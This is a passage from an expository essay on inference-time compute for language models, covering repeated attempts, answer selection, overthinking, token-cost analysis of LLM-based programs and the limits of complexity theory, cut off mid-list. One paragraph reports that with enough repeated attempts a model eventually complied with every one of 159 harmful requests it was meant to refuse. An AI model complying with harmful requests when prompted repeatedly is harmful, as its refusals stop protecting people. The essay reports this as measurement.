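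A simple case explains it. Let the values of p be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark. The failure rate after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)ᵏ:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1)

| Attempts | Failure rate on one problem with p = 0.5 | Failure rate on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Practically zero | 1% |

After k attempts, the model has solved most problems whose chance p of being solved in a single attempt is well above 1/k, and few whose p is well below 1/k. The share of problems with p below 1/k shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, and these problems account for most of the remaining failures (about 63% when k is large).

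Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law k⁻ᵇ exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 scales as pᵇ⁻¹. They measure failure as minus the logarithm of the success rate, which almost equals the failure rate when failures are rare. An even spread of p has b = 1, so doubling the attempts halves the failures. With b = 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts. In data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse, the failure rate on each item did fall exponentially. One model, Llama 3 8B, eventually complied with every harmful request. It had no tail of nearly impossible items, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

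A tester can therefore estimate how p varies across a benchmark from a modest number of attempts, then forecast coverage for a much larger number. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve fit. However, the forecast depends most on the problems that the model never solved in the sample, and their p could be tiny or zero. The exponent also depends on the benchmark as much as on the model, so removing the hardest problems would change it.

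Researchers usually plot accuracy or coverage against the logarithm of the budget. Many of Brown and colleagues' curves are close to straight lines when plotted this way, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points. This happens if as many problems have a success rate per attempt, p, between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and so on, because each tenfold increase then makes another group of the same size likely to be solved. The line must eventually flatten because coverage cannot exceed 100%.

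In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted one formula to the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of attempts. They used 106 models with under a billion parameters and eight simple tasks. Because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same computation, they found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

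### Choosing the right attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone who needs an answer has to know which attempt to use. A proof checker can identify a correct formal proof, but Brown and colleagues had no such checker for ordinary mathematics problems. They chose answers by voting, which fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, or with a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama 3 8B rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain in accuracy from these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

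Hariri and colleagues found the same gap in newer models. Their August 2026 release contains 1,403,520 attempts, with 80 attempts per question for each model setup. On 120 competition mathematics questions, the median coverage of 20 setups rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80. The strongest on a single attempt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, got these results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.6% |
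| 80 attempts, most common answer | 78.3% |
| 80 attempts, answer with the highest average token log-probability | 65.8% |
| 80 attempts, any answer right (coverage) | 91.7% |

Choosing by token probability became less accurate as attempts were added, probably because the highest of 80 scores tends to go to an answer whose score is too high. On 186 newer problems, Hariri and colleagues had a model grade each attempt without seeing the right answer. For 8% to 16% of the problems, depending on the setup, at least one attempt was right, but the better of the two methods, grading or voting, failed to select it. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) instead checks individual claims within each solution. In several tests, this method's accuracy rose more steadily than voting's, though not at every budget.

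Coverage, the share of questions answered correctly at least once, means little on multiple-choice tests. On 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, which has up to ten options per question, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high effort averaged 45% accuracy per attempt and reached 82% coverage after 80 attempts. Blind guessing among ten options would reach almost 100%. The 650 questions the model never got right are more informative, since they show that it consistently chose wrong answers.

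Even a fairly good checker limits the gain from more attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half the accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts the model makes. According to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), Stroebl and colleagues showed that such errors limit how much repeated attempts can help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that earlier work on programming found the best number of attempts is often small. Easy problems need few attempts, and on hard ones a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

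### What extra attempts bought in 2026

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much of their coverage cheap models can turn into right answers. In their October study, SELF-POT, five such models attempted 350 tasks: 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 in operating apps and 30 at a computer's command line. Each model answered once, and in most cases was also run with two and four times the token limit of a single answer. The cost included every call the models made to choose or criticize answers.

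For each programming task, each model wrote three programs, and at least one was right in 457 of 500 cases. When the model then read all three and picked one, only 376 submissions were right, largely because it often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the number to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples instead raised it to 453 and cost 12% to 49% less, because it needed no further model calls.

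The mathematics problems had no public examples to run. Given 292 sets of three answers, a model acting as judge (with the first answer as a fallback) picked a correct answer for 186 and a vote did so for 182, a difference that could be due to chance. On the app tasks, drafting several plans and choosing one lowered average accuracy by more than four points. Two of the models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so this result is weak evidence about whether comparing plans would help if the procedure worked.

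Switching to a better model can also improve accuracy more than extra attempts do, sometimes for less money. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of the 60 mathematics problems with one attempt and 52 with three attempts and a judge, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt, at 10.3 cents per problem. DeepSeek's off-peak price, about half as much, made Flash with a judge cheaper than Opus, though still less accurate. Yang and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences in their results are uncertain.

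### When more attempts can't replace a longer chain

Repeated attempts help only if each one is long enough to have a reasonable chance of succeeding. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which slightly shorter chains of thought do exponentially worse. The input lists the links of two identical networks with scrambled labels. Given a starting point, the model must say which of two end points belongs to the same network. Each network is a row of junctions, with two routes from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. The routes look alike from the junction, so the model has to guess which is shorter.

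Suppose there are 100 pairs of routes in a row, each with a 10-step route and a 20-step route, and ignore wrong turns that lead back. A model that guesses takes 1,500 steps on average. With a limit of 1,500 steps, it reaches the end in 54% of attempts. With a limit of 1,300, it has to guess the short route at least 70 times out of 100, which happens about once in 25,000 attempts. If the row is twice as long and the limit is 2,600, the chance is below one in 100 million. The number of extra attempts needed to make each chain 13% shorter therefore grows exponentially with the length of the row.

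Mirtaheri and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for any method that explores outward from the start, one point at a time. They did not prove that transformers must work this way. For transformers, they proved that a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing on connectivity problems, assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain L. The vote adds so little depth that the whole procedure stays within TC⁰.

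The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on records of a systematic search, and it solved every network of the largest size tested. Another, trained only on shortest routes, solved none, because it couldn't identify the short route in advance or recover from a wrong turn. Three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters needed reasoning chains of roughly 1,000 tokens before their accuracy rose above guessing. Voting across attempts helped only once accuracy was above guessing. The researchers expect the best combination of chain length and number of attempts to depend on the problem.

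### Checking unfinished work

A search over partial solutions can avoid some of this exponential growth. If a solution takes ten correct choices in a row, with three options each, random attempts succeed once in 59,049 tries on average. A checker that recognizes a wrong choice immediately reduces the work to at most 30 tries, much as voting on every step did for the Tower of Hanoi. But if the checker rejects a correct choice 5% of the time, the search loses the only correct path about 40% of the time. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) reduces this risk by letting the search return to earlier partial solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of mathematics problems, this often gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens.

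Feedback can also guide revisions to a complete answer. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared methods on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Token budget | Reasoning alone | Best of several attempts | Revising after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 73% | 78% | 93% |

At 20,000 tokens, the methods with feedback reached at least 97.8%, while the other two levelled off well below 100%. With only 15 tasks, each task accounts for almost seven percentage points, but the gap at 5,000 tokens is larger. The best method at one budget can evidently be the wrong choice at another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports the same about models, whose accuracy curves cross as the budget grows.

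### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Letting a single chain run longer can also make answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes accuracy that often rises with chain length, peaks and then falls. It also notes that wrong answers tend to have longer chains, but this is weak evidence of overthinking, since a hard question can cause both a long chain and a wrong answer. Experiments that force a model to continue are more convincing. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy in such experiments as improving at first, then dropping as the model starts to repeat itself. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

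Yang and colleagues give a formula for revision that helps explain the difference. If a model's first answers are right with probability p, and revision corrects a share r of the wrong ones but spoils a share d of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

If revision corrects 20% of wrong first answers (r) and spoils 5% of right ones (d), it raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on hard problems, where half the first answers are right, but lowers it by 2.5 points on easy problems, where 90% are right.

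In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for right answers that models later abandoned. They cut chains of thought at every line break and made the model answer from the text so far. For five models that reason about images, stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer. It also counts lucky guesses, just as coverage does. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, yet models abandoned right answers on 11% of those and 24% of open questions. Simply stopping earlier shortened the chains but didn't reduce these losses.

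Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, use a simple model to derive the number of reasoning steps that minimizes error. Each step is a choice among m options, and the error of one choice grows as m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. Errors add up over the steps. With d = 3, choosing directly among a million answers has a relative error of 10,000. Nine steps with about 4.6 options each reduce it to 25, but 20 steps with two options each give 32. With only four possible answers, two steps are worse than one. These figures come from an upper bound, and the model doesn't let later steps correct earlier ones, so they show how a best length can arise but don't predict it for a real system.

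Training can shift the token limit at which accuracy peaks. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. On competition mathematics, the model's accuracy at that limit rose by 34.8 points, but with 64,000 tokens available it scored 30.2 points below the original model. The trained model rarely used the extra tokens. A curve measured before such training would poorly predict the same model's accuracy afterward.

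### Accuracy against budget, and cost against size

Most of these curves plot accuracy against the amount of computation used at inference, for a fixed set of tasks. Complexity analysis describes how the computation needed to get a correct answer every time grows with problem size. Benchmark curves don't include problem size, so even a curve that fits the data perfectly can't predict how much computation a problem twice as large would need.

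*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) reports how accuracy changed with problem size in five models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding numbers, checking brackets, finding the parity of a bit string and looking up an item by position, at sizes from 2 to 500, with 100 instances of each size. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with size toward a floor. On addition, the part of accuracy above the floor dropped to 37% of its starting value at 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied this size by about 1.6.

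The average length of correct answers grew as a power of the problem size. On the lookup task, doubling the list made the output 43% to 48% longer. Larger models didn't consistently give shorter answers. These averages exclude failed attempts, and Laber and colleagues didn't vary the token limit, so the results don't show how many tokens a model needs for a given accuracy.

If accuracy falls exponentially with problem size, the coverage formula implies that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially, even if an ordinary program could solve the problem in n steps. For example, if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ on every instance of size n, and a perfect checker is available, reaching 95% coverage takes 4 attempts at size 10, 38 at size 50 and 505 at size 100. Longer chains might keep the total computation close to linear, but we can't determine this from the formula, because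 p, the chance of success on one attempt, depends on how long each chain is allowed to be.

To connect the two kinds of curve, researchers would have to measure p for individual instances at many sizes and chain lengths, using the same model and method of generating instances throughout. Repeated attempts would show how quickly p approaches 0 on the hardest instances as size grows. Varying the chain length would show how much of that decline extra tokens can reverse. The computation they count would have to include failed attempts and the checker. Researchers could then find how many tokens 90% accuracy requires at each size, fit a curve to that growth, and test its predictions on larger instances.

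Wu and colleagues' grid of problems, sizes and budgets is close to this design, but it has only 32 instances of each size and one chain per instance. At a true accuracy of 90%, that gives a standard error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 tokens, Nemotron-253B's accuracy on the "closest" version of four sum didn't fall steadily as the lists got longer. The required budget may therefore not always rise with size, which would complicate fitting a growth rate.

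## Can algorithms be analysed with a model call as the basic operation?

Classical analysis also works for a program that calls a language model many times, with the model call as its unit. An analyst can count the calls, just as one counts the comparisons in merge sort, without any theory of what happens inside each call.

Engineers already write running-time formulas that include model calls. *SAGE* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system whose running time is O(K(L + E)), where L is the time for one model call, E is the time to run the code that the model writes, and K is the maximum number of revision rounds. The formula correctly shows that doubling K doubles the longest possible run. But the designers choose K, so they can't use the formula to work out how many rounds a good fraud detector needs.

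### Pricing a forward pass

Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, argue that this kind of counting should become a standard tool for designing multi-agent systems. Their unit is a single forward pass, which produces one token. The compute for a pass is m·n, where m is the size of the model and n is the number of tokens it reads. A call that reads n tokens and writes w tokens therefore takes roughly m·n·w compute, as long as the output is no longer than the input.

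The analysis also relies on two assumptions. First, each model has a capabilities set, the tasks it can reliably perform, and a design may use the model only for those tasks. Second, the analyst may assume an "oracle decomposition", which splits the problem into suitable pieces by some unspecified means. If the split turns out to save a lot, that is a reason to look for a practical way to do it.

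For example, suppose a system has to handle k kinds of task. One large generalist could read every input, or a delegator could read a few tokens at the start that identify the task, then pass the input to a small specialist. If a model's size must grow in proportion to the number of tasks it can do, the specialists use about 1/k as much compute as the generalist on long inputs. Even a huge delegator adds little compute because it reads so few tokens, so developers would save more compute by shrinking the specialists. This would change if the delegator had to read the whole input.

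### Twenty bugs in a hundred functions

Meyerson and Qiu's main example is a codebase with k functions of l tokens each, or n = kl tokens in total. It contains b bugs, at most one per function. One agent finds bugs and another, the debugger, fixes them.

In the first design, both agents reread the whole conversation each time, including every earlier version of the code, and the debugger rewrites all the code to fix one bug. Meyerson and Qiu describe this as common practice. By the i-th bug, the input is about i·n tokens long. The debugger writes n tokens, and the computation for each is i·n times the model's size, so the computation for this bug is about i·n² times the model's size. The total over all b bugs is on the order of b²n², or b²k²l².

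In the second design, the first agent checks one function at a time. The debugger reads and rewrites only the faulty function, at a cost of about l² per bug and bl² in total. Dividing the two totals gives a saving on the order of

b²k²l² / bl² = bk²

With 20 bugs and 100 functions, that is a factor of 200,000, or about 73,000 if the constants are kept. Leaving out the old versions accounts for the factor of b. Working on one function at a time contributes one factor of k by shortening the input and another by shortening the output.

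One of those factors of k depends on counting the whole input again for every output token. Real systems process the input once and store the results, and the commercial providers whose prices Meyerson and Qiu cite also charge for it once per call. Counted that way, the first design's total is on the order of b²kl and the second's is on the order of bl, so the saving falls to a factor of bk, or 2,000. Attention still goes over the stored text for every new token, so the saving moves back toward a factor of bk² when the text is very long. The second design's total is far lower under either rule.

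It also needs a complete, correct and short description of what every function should do. Without one, an agent that sees only one function could easily miss a bug in how two functions work together. Meyerson and Qiu think the possible saving is a reason to find out whether models can write such descriptions.

### Errors passed between calls

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, had already included accuracy in an analysis of this kind. They represent the program as a graph in which each node is either ordinary code or a model call together with the code that writes its prompt and reads its reply. They assign each node a measure of resource use and an error, and they bound the error of its output in terms of the errors in its inputs.

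How errors combine depends on what the node does. If it adds up counts from several calls, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. If it picks whichever program passes a set of tests, only the best input matters. For merging sorted lists, Chen and colleagues proved that the largest error in the final list is no greater than the largest error in any of the parts. The proof assumes that each part comes back in order and with the right number of items. It doesn't cover lists with missing items, and Llama-3-70B, one of the models they tested, tended to leave items out of long lists.

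They used this model to sort 200 numbers by splitting them into shorter lists, sorting each with one call, and merging the results with ordinary code. Four calls could run at once. If the time for a call is proportional to the length of its list, the total time is that length multiplied by the number of rounds:

| Numbers per call | Calls | Rounds of four | Predicted time (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
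| 10 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| 67 | 3 | 1 | 67 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

The experiment produced the same zigzag, with a dip at 50 numbers per call, where the four calls exactly fill one round. Using 10 numbers per call should take just as long and make fewer errors, but requires sending the instructions 20 times instead of four.

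This test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers only simulated the parallel calls. They timed the calls and combined the times using the same formula that gave the prediction. The match shows that the time for a call grew roughly in proportion to the length of its list, but not that four calls can run in parallel without slowing each other down.

Accuracy was harder to predict. In another task, the program had to find a passcode in a long text full of similar passcodes. It split the text into overlapping chunks, asked the model about each one and took a vote. The model could overlook the passcode in a large chunk, or report a wrong one from a chunk that didn't contain it. Smaller chunks make the passcode harder to overlook, but there are more of them, so there are more chances for a false report. With 100 chunks and a 3% rate of false reports, the vote would include about three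 wrong passcodes along with the right one.

Llama-3-8B made both mistakes and did best with chunks of intermediate size. Llama-3-70B rarely made the second mistake and generally did better with smaller chunks. The analysis explains both patterns, but only once an experiment has shown which mistakes each model makes. The formula predicted the fastest chunk size without needing such an experiment. With four calls at a time, it predicted 40% of the text, which matched the experimental result.

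### Forecasts for GPT-6 Astra

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) extended the accounting to everything a program does around a model, including storing results, retrieving them and checking answers. In a chain of n steps where each step needs only the previous answer, the paper found that the total number of input tokens grows as n² if every call repeats the full history, but as n if each call receives only what it needs.

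They tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem:

| Design | Input tokens per chain | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, with the full history | 35,124 | 67 of 70 |
| Step by step, with only what is needed, plus a check | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |
| The whole chain in one call | 1,311 | 65 of 70 |

The first design used about 11 times as many input tokens as the second. The difference in cost can be smaller, because providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored. On an earlier set of chains, allowing for this discount reduced an 11-fold saving to about threefold.

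Zhao and colleagues also used an error rate they had measured to forecast success rates. On chains of 16 arithmetic steps, GPT-6 Astra got about 4.9% of steps wrong. If errors are independent, it should complete 0.951¹⁶, or 44.8%, of the chains. It completed 51 of 100, and the difference could be due to chance.

The same error rate, ε, shows how often to check the work. Suppose a program checks every k steps, each check costs as much as c model calls, and the program repeats all k steps if it finds a mistake. There are n/k segments. Each attempt at a segment costs k + c, and a segment takes (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average, so the expected cost is

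(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

When a check counts as one call, this comes to 33.6 calls for checking after every step, 24.4 for checking after every four steps, and 38 for checking only at the end. The measured total for checking after every four steps was 24.2 calls. The forecasts worked well even though the error rate varied sharply within a chain, but they relied on first measuring the same model on the same kind of task.

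### Reasoning as a random search

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, try to derive the chance of success itself. They represent a model's reasoning as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are skills. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step, the model has some probability of moving to the right skill and another of applying it correctly once there. The product of these two probabilities, r, is the chance that the step makes progress. A failed step uses tokens but doesn't undo earlier progress.

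The chance of finishing within T steps is then the chance of at least m successes in T tries:

Σ (from j = m to T) C(T, j) rʲ(1 − r)ᵀ⁻ʲ

Here C(T, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the T steps succeed. The average number of steps needed is m/r. For a task with five skills, a 20% chance of progress per step and 25 tokens per step, the formula gives:

| Token budget | Chance of success |
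|---|---|
| 125 | 0.03% |
| 250 | 3.3% |
| 500 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 92% |

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive similar formulas for repeated attempts and for branching, where the model tries each step several times in parallel and a perfect verifier selects a successful try. Branching works better than a single chain when each step is unlikely to succeed, and worse when nearly every step succeeds. For example, if attention takes up most of the computation and success is rare, four branches are about 32 times as likely as a single chain to succeed on a five-skill task with the same total computation.

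Averaged over tasks of different difficulty, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This resembles published curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The analysis also reproduces the rise in coverage that Brown and colleagues measured with repeated attempts, and the plateau that voting reaches.

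These matches are weak evidence for the theory. For the AIME curves, the researchers picked plausible values for the unknown quantities instead of measuring them. For coverage and voting, they fitted a spread of success rates directly to the data, and such a fit doesn't require a skill graph. They also set the frequency of the most common wrong answer so that voting accuracy would level off at the observed value.

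Still, this theory comes close to providing the function that complexity analysis would need. For long tasks, the token budget needed for any fixed accuracy below 100% approaches m/r times the tokens per step, where m is the number of skill applications. If m grew as n log n and r stayed the same, the budget would grow as n log n too. However, the theory gives no way to work out m and r for a new problem and a given model. It also implies that a model is almost certain to succeed at any task with r above zero if it has enough tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the Tower of Hanoi results, where models failed with most of their budget unused. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues discuss chains that an early mistake ruins for good, but their main formulas leave this out.

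### Whether the call succeeds

The main objection to using a model call as the basic operation is that it assumes the call works. Unlike a comparison between two numbers, a model call can give the wrong result, and a theory of model reasoning would have to predict how often that happens. Putting "fix a bug in one function" in a model's capabilities set instead assumes that the model will succeed at it. Meyerson and Qiu acknowledge that they left errors out and that a fuller analysis would have to include them.

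The cost formula also leaves out reasoning tokens. In the debugging example, the output consists only of rewritten code, but a reasoning model might write thousands of tokens before it changes a line. Nobody can yet derive how many it needs (the required token budget).

Voting on repeated calls made up for errors in the million-step Tower of Hanoi run. Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, gives a general condition under which this works. The model must be right with probability at least ½ + η on every possible query, for some fixed η above zero, and repeated replies must be independent. A majority vote over N calls is then wrong with probability at most e^(−2η²N). With η = 0.1, 300 calls bring this below 0.3%. Wang argues that language models fail the condition because they are open-ended systems with no fixed standard of correctness. Sorting and arithmetic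 do have such a standard, but a model still fails the condition on these tasks if it is usually wrong on even one query.

Independence can also fail when a system stores its reply and returns it whenever the same query comes up again. A follow-up paper, *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026), points out that repeating the query then adds no information.

The best reply to the objection is that many design choices don't depend on the error rate. Two programs can ask the same model the same question at every step, while one sends the full history and the other sends only the last answer. Counting tokens shows that the first needs more computation on long chains, however reliable the model is. With a measured error rate, the same kind of analysis can also find the interval between checks that needs the least computation.

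The reply works less well when two designs give the model different tasks. Any problem takes just one call if the call is "solve the whole problem", and counting calls doesn't show whether that call will succeed. In the GPT-6 Astra experiment, the single-call design used the fewest input tokens. Zhao and colleagues note that it changes the operation being measured, so their step-by-step analysis doesn't cover it. If a user could recognize wrong answers and retry them, and each retry had the same chance of success, this design would average about 1,400 input tokens per solved chain, less than half as many as the checked step-by-step design. With a weaker model that almost never got through 16 problems in one call, the step-by-step design could use fewer input tokens per solved chain.

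## Why is there no theory comparable to complexity analysis?

Counting model calls doesn't explain what happens inside a call. Merge sort has no such gap because it meets six conditions. We know its program and can prove it correct. Its problem size has an obvious measure, its basic operation always means the same thing, and results about it carry over to other machines. Its inputs can grow without limit. A trained model fails some of these conditions badly and others only slightly.

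### What merge sort has and a model lacks

Anyone can download an open-weight model and list every multiplication in a forward pass, so the amount of computation in a pass is easy to calculate. But nobody can tell from that list which method the model will use to solve a problem, and the method may change with the prompt. When told only to think step by step, GPT-5.2 often solved triplet matching by the linear method that Tomlinson and colleagues had used in their proof. On the majority problem, it often did not count step by step even when told to. Not knowing the method is the most damaging of the six failures, because a bound on running time is derived from the method's steps.

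The second condition, a proof of correctness, doesn't rule out randomness. The Miller–Rabin primality test makes random choices, but for any composite number, each round has at most a one-in-four chance of failing to detect that it is composite. The chance that ten independent rounds all fail is less than one in a million. For a model, we have only an average over the instances that a tester drew, and it may be wrong every time on some of them. On tasks with a mechanical checker, we can partly make up for this by rejecting wrong answers, trying again and counting the extra attempts, but we can't do this on tasks without one.

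Complexity analysis needs a measure of problem size, such as the length of a list or the number of links in a network, but much of what people ask of models has no natural one. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that many popular benchmarks lack such a measure. Researchers who shorten chains of thought therefore report results such as "30% shorter" and can't tell whether the reduction would grow on larger problems. The length of the question is a poor substitute, because a problem as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. Sorting and subset sum do have a natural measure of size, whether a model or an ordinary program solves them.

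The basic operation is a smaller problem. Within one model, generating each token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but the token can be wrong, whereas the analysis of merge sort assumes that every comparison is correct.

Results about one language model carry over poorly to another. Switching from one ordinary computer to another raises the running time by at most a polynomial, but switching models can determine whether any token budget is enough, as River Crossing with three pairs showed. Lower bounds, however, hold for every machine that the proof covers. The order of difficulty that Wu and colleagues measured also roughly carries over between models, but the number of tokens does not.

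### A finite machine

The last condition, unlimited inputs, leads to an objection to any asymptotic analysis of models. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million. It can receive at most about 10 to the power of 5,000,000 different inputs, and it can write at most a million tokens before the window is full. Its token use is therefore bounded by a constant, which makes it O(1) for every problem, including subset sum. Lists too long for the window have no token count. The claim that this model sorts with O(n log n) tokens is therefore true but uninformative.

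Real computers are finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, so strictly speaking, every program on it also either finishes in constant time or never finishes. Programmers are still right to choose merge sort over insertion sort for long lists.

Asymptotic analysis works for the laptop for two reasons. First, merge sort's limit of n log₂ n comparisons has a small constant and holds for short lists as well as long ones, so it covers the lists that fit on a finite machine. Second, the program is separate from the machine, so someone who runs out of memory can move the same program to a larger computer and the proof still applies.

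When the constants are large, asymptotic results give little guidance even for ordinary computers. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) time (Aaronson, 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*). Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that it becomes faster than naive search only at about 10 million variables, where neither method would ever finish. Aaronson also expected no practical use soon for another new algorithm, which lowered the time to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, from n log n to n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that saves less than one part in a hundred billion. In November, OpenAI reduced the time to about n√log n and proved a matching lower bound for one type of circuit, as Root.cz reports. With equal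 constants, this would be about 5.5 times faster than n log n for a billion points, so it might matter in practice.

A model can pass the first test. GPT-5.2's token use on the majority problem grew roughly linearly from 5 to 101 bits, so the trend was visible without astronomically long inputs. A model fails the second test because its program and its limits are in the same weights. Lengthening the window often takes further training, which changes the program, and there is no proof to carry over. Accuracy may also fall long before the window is full.

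The objection therefore shows that big-O notation is the wrong form for a claim about one fixed model. A theory could still predict, for example, that a model needs at most 40n + 200 tokens for 90% accuracy on lists of up to 5,000 items. Merge sort's n log₂ n is an explicit formula of this kind. The circuit proofs avoid the problem by letting the numbers inside the transformer get more precise as n grows, but then the theorem applies to an infinite family of networks rather than a single usable one.

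### The same size, a different difficulty

Two problems can have the same size and the same algorithm and still differ in difficulty for a model. Adding two 20-digit numbers takes the same steps in base 9 as in base 10, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. But a model has seen far more sums in base 10, because people write nearly all their sums that way. Any formula that depends only on problem size gives both tasks the same token budget.

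A forum post, *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, describes a trade-off between using a network's capacity to memorize facts and patterns and using it to carry out a general procedure. Memorizing takes more capacity as tasks become more varied, while a general procedure takes a fixed amount. A network could memorize the products of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but no network could do the same for the about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. A trained model probably combines the two strategies, and the training data affect where it switches from one to the other.

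The clearest evidence comes from Palod and colleagues' maze network, which did well on mazes like those in its training data but failed on almost all the empty grids. Wu and colleagues' rankings provide less clear evidence. The average correlation in LLM Complexity was 0.92 for two models from the same family and 0.81 for models from different families. Wu and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives each family its own "dialect" of difficulty. But models in a family also tend to share an architecture and later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

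A theory could include training data as a second variable. The learning results do this by counting examples, but only of a single task. Nobody knows how many examples of sorting trillions of tokens of text contain, or how much a programming tutorial about sorting should count.

### Worst cases, averages and the simplex method

Classical theory has a similar gap for heuristics, methods that usually work well but have no useful guarantee. A correct worst-case bound can be a poor guide to ordinary use. Quicksort, for example, picks one item, separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. If it always picks the first item, sorting a list of 1,000 items already in order takes 499,500 comparisons, while the average over all orders is about 11,000.

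Average-case analysis studies this second kind of number, the expected running time over random inputs. Its weakness is that the analyst has to choose the distribution of inputs. If people mostly give quicksort lists that are nearly in order, the average over all orders is the wrong average to use.

The best-known attempt to do better concerns the simplex method, which solves linear programs. A linear program asks for the largest value of a quantity such as profit, subject to limits on weighted sums of the variables. The allowed solutions form a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. In practice, the number of moves grows about linearly with the size of the program. In 1972, researchers constructed linear programs on which it grows exponentially. Later proofs showed that the average over random linear programs is polynomial, but *Beyond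 Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) calls this explanation incomplete because random programs have a very different structure from real ones.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. An adversary picks a linear program, random noise with standard deviation σ changes every number in it, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. The smoothed complexity is the largest average that the adversary can force. It equals the worst case when σ is zero and approaches the average case when σ is very large. If hard instances are isolated, even a little noise moves the program away from them.

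Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of the simplex method is polynomial. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) gives their bound for d variables and n constraints as O(σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶) and, 24 years after their result, improves it to O(σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) log(n)^(7/4)) moves. With 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 10¹⁹⁷ steps and the second about 12,000 moves.

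Textbook accounts often treat this as the case in which theory caught up with practice. Bach and colleagues disagree, for three reasons:

- In most real linear programs, less than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero. The noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros alone, a version of the 1972 example still takes exponentially many moves under one standard rule.
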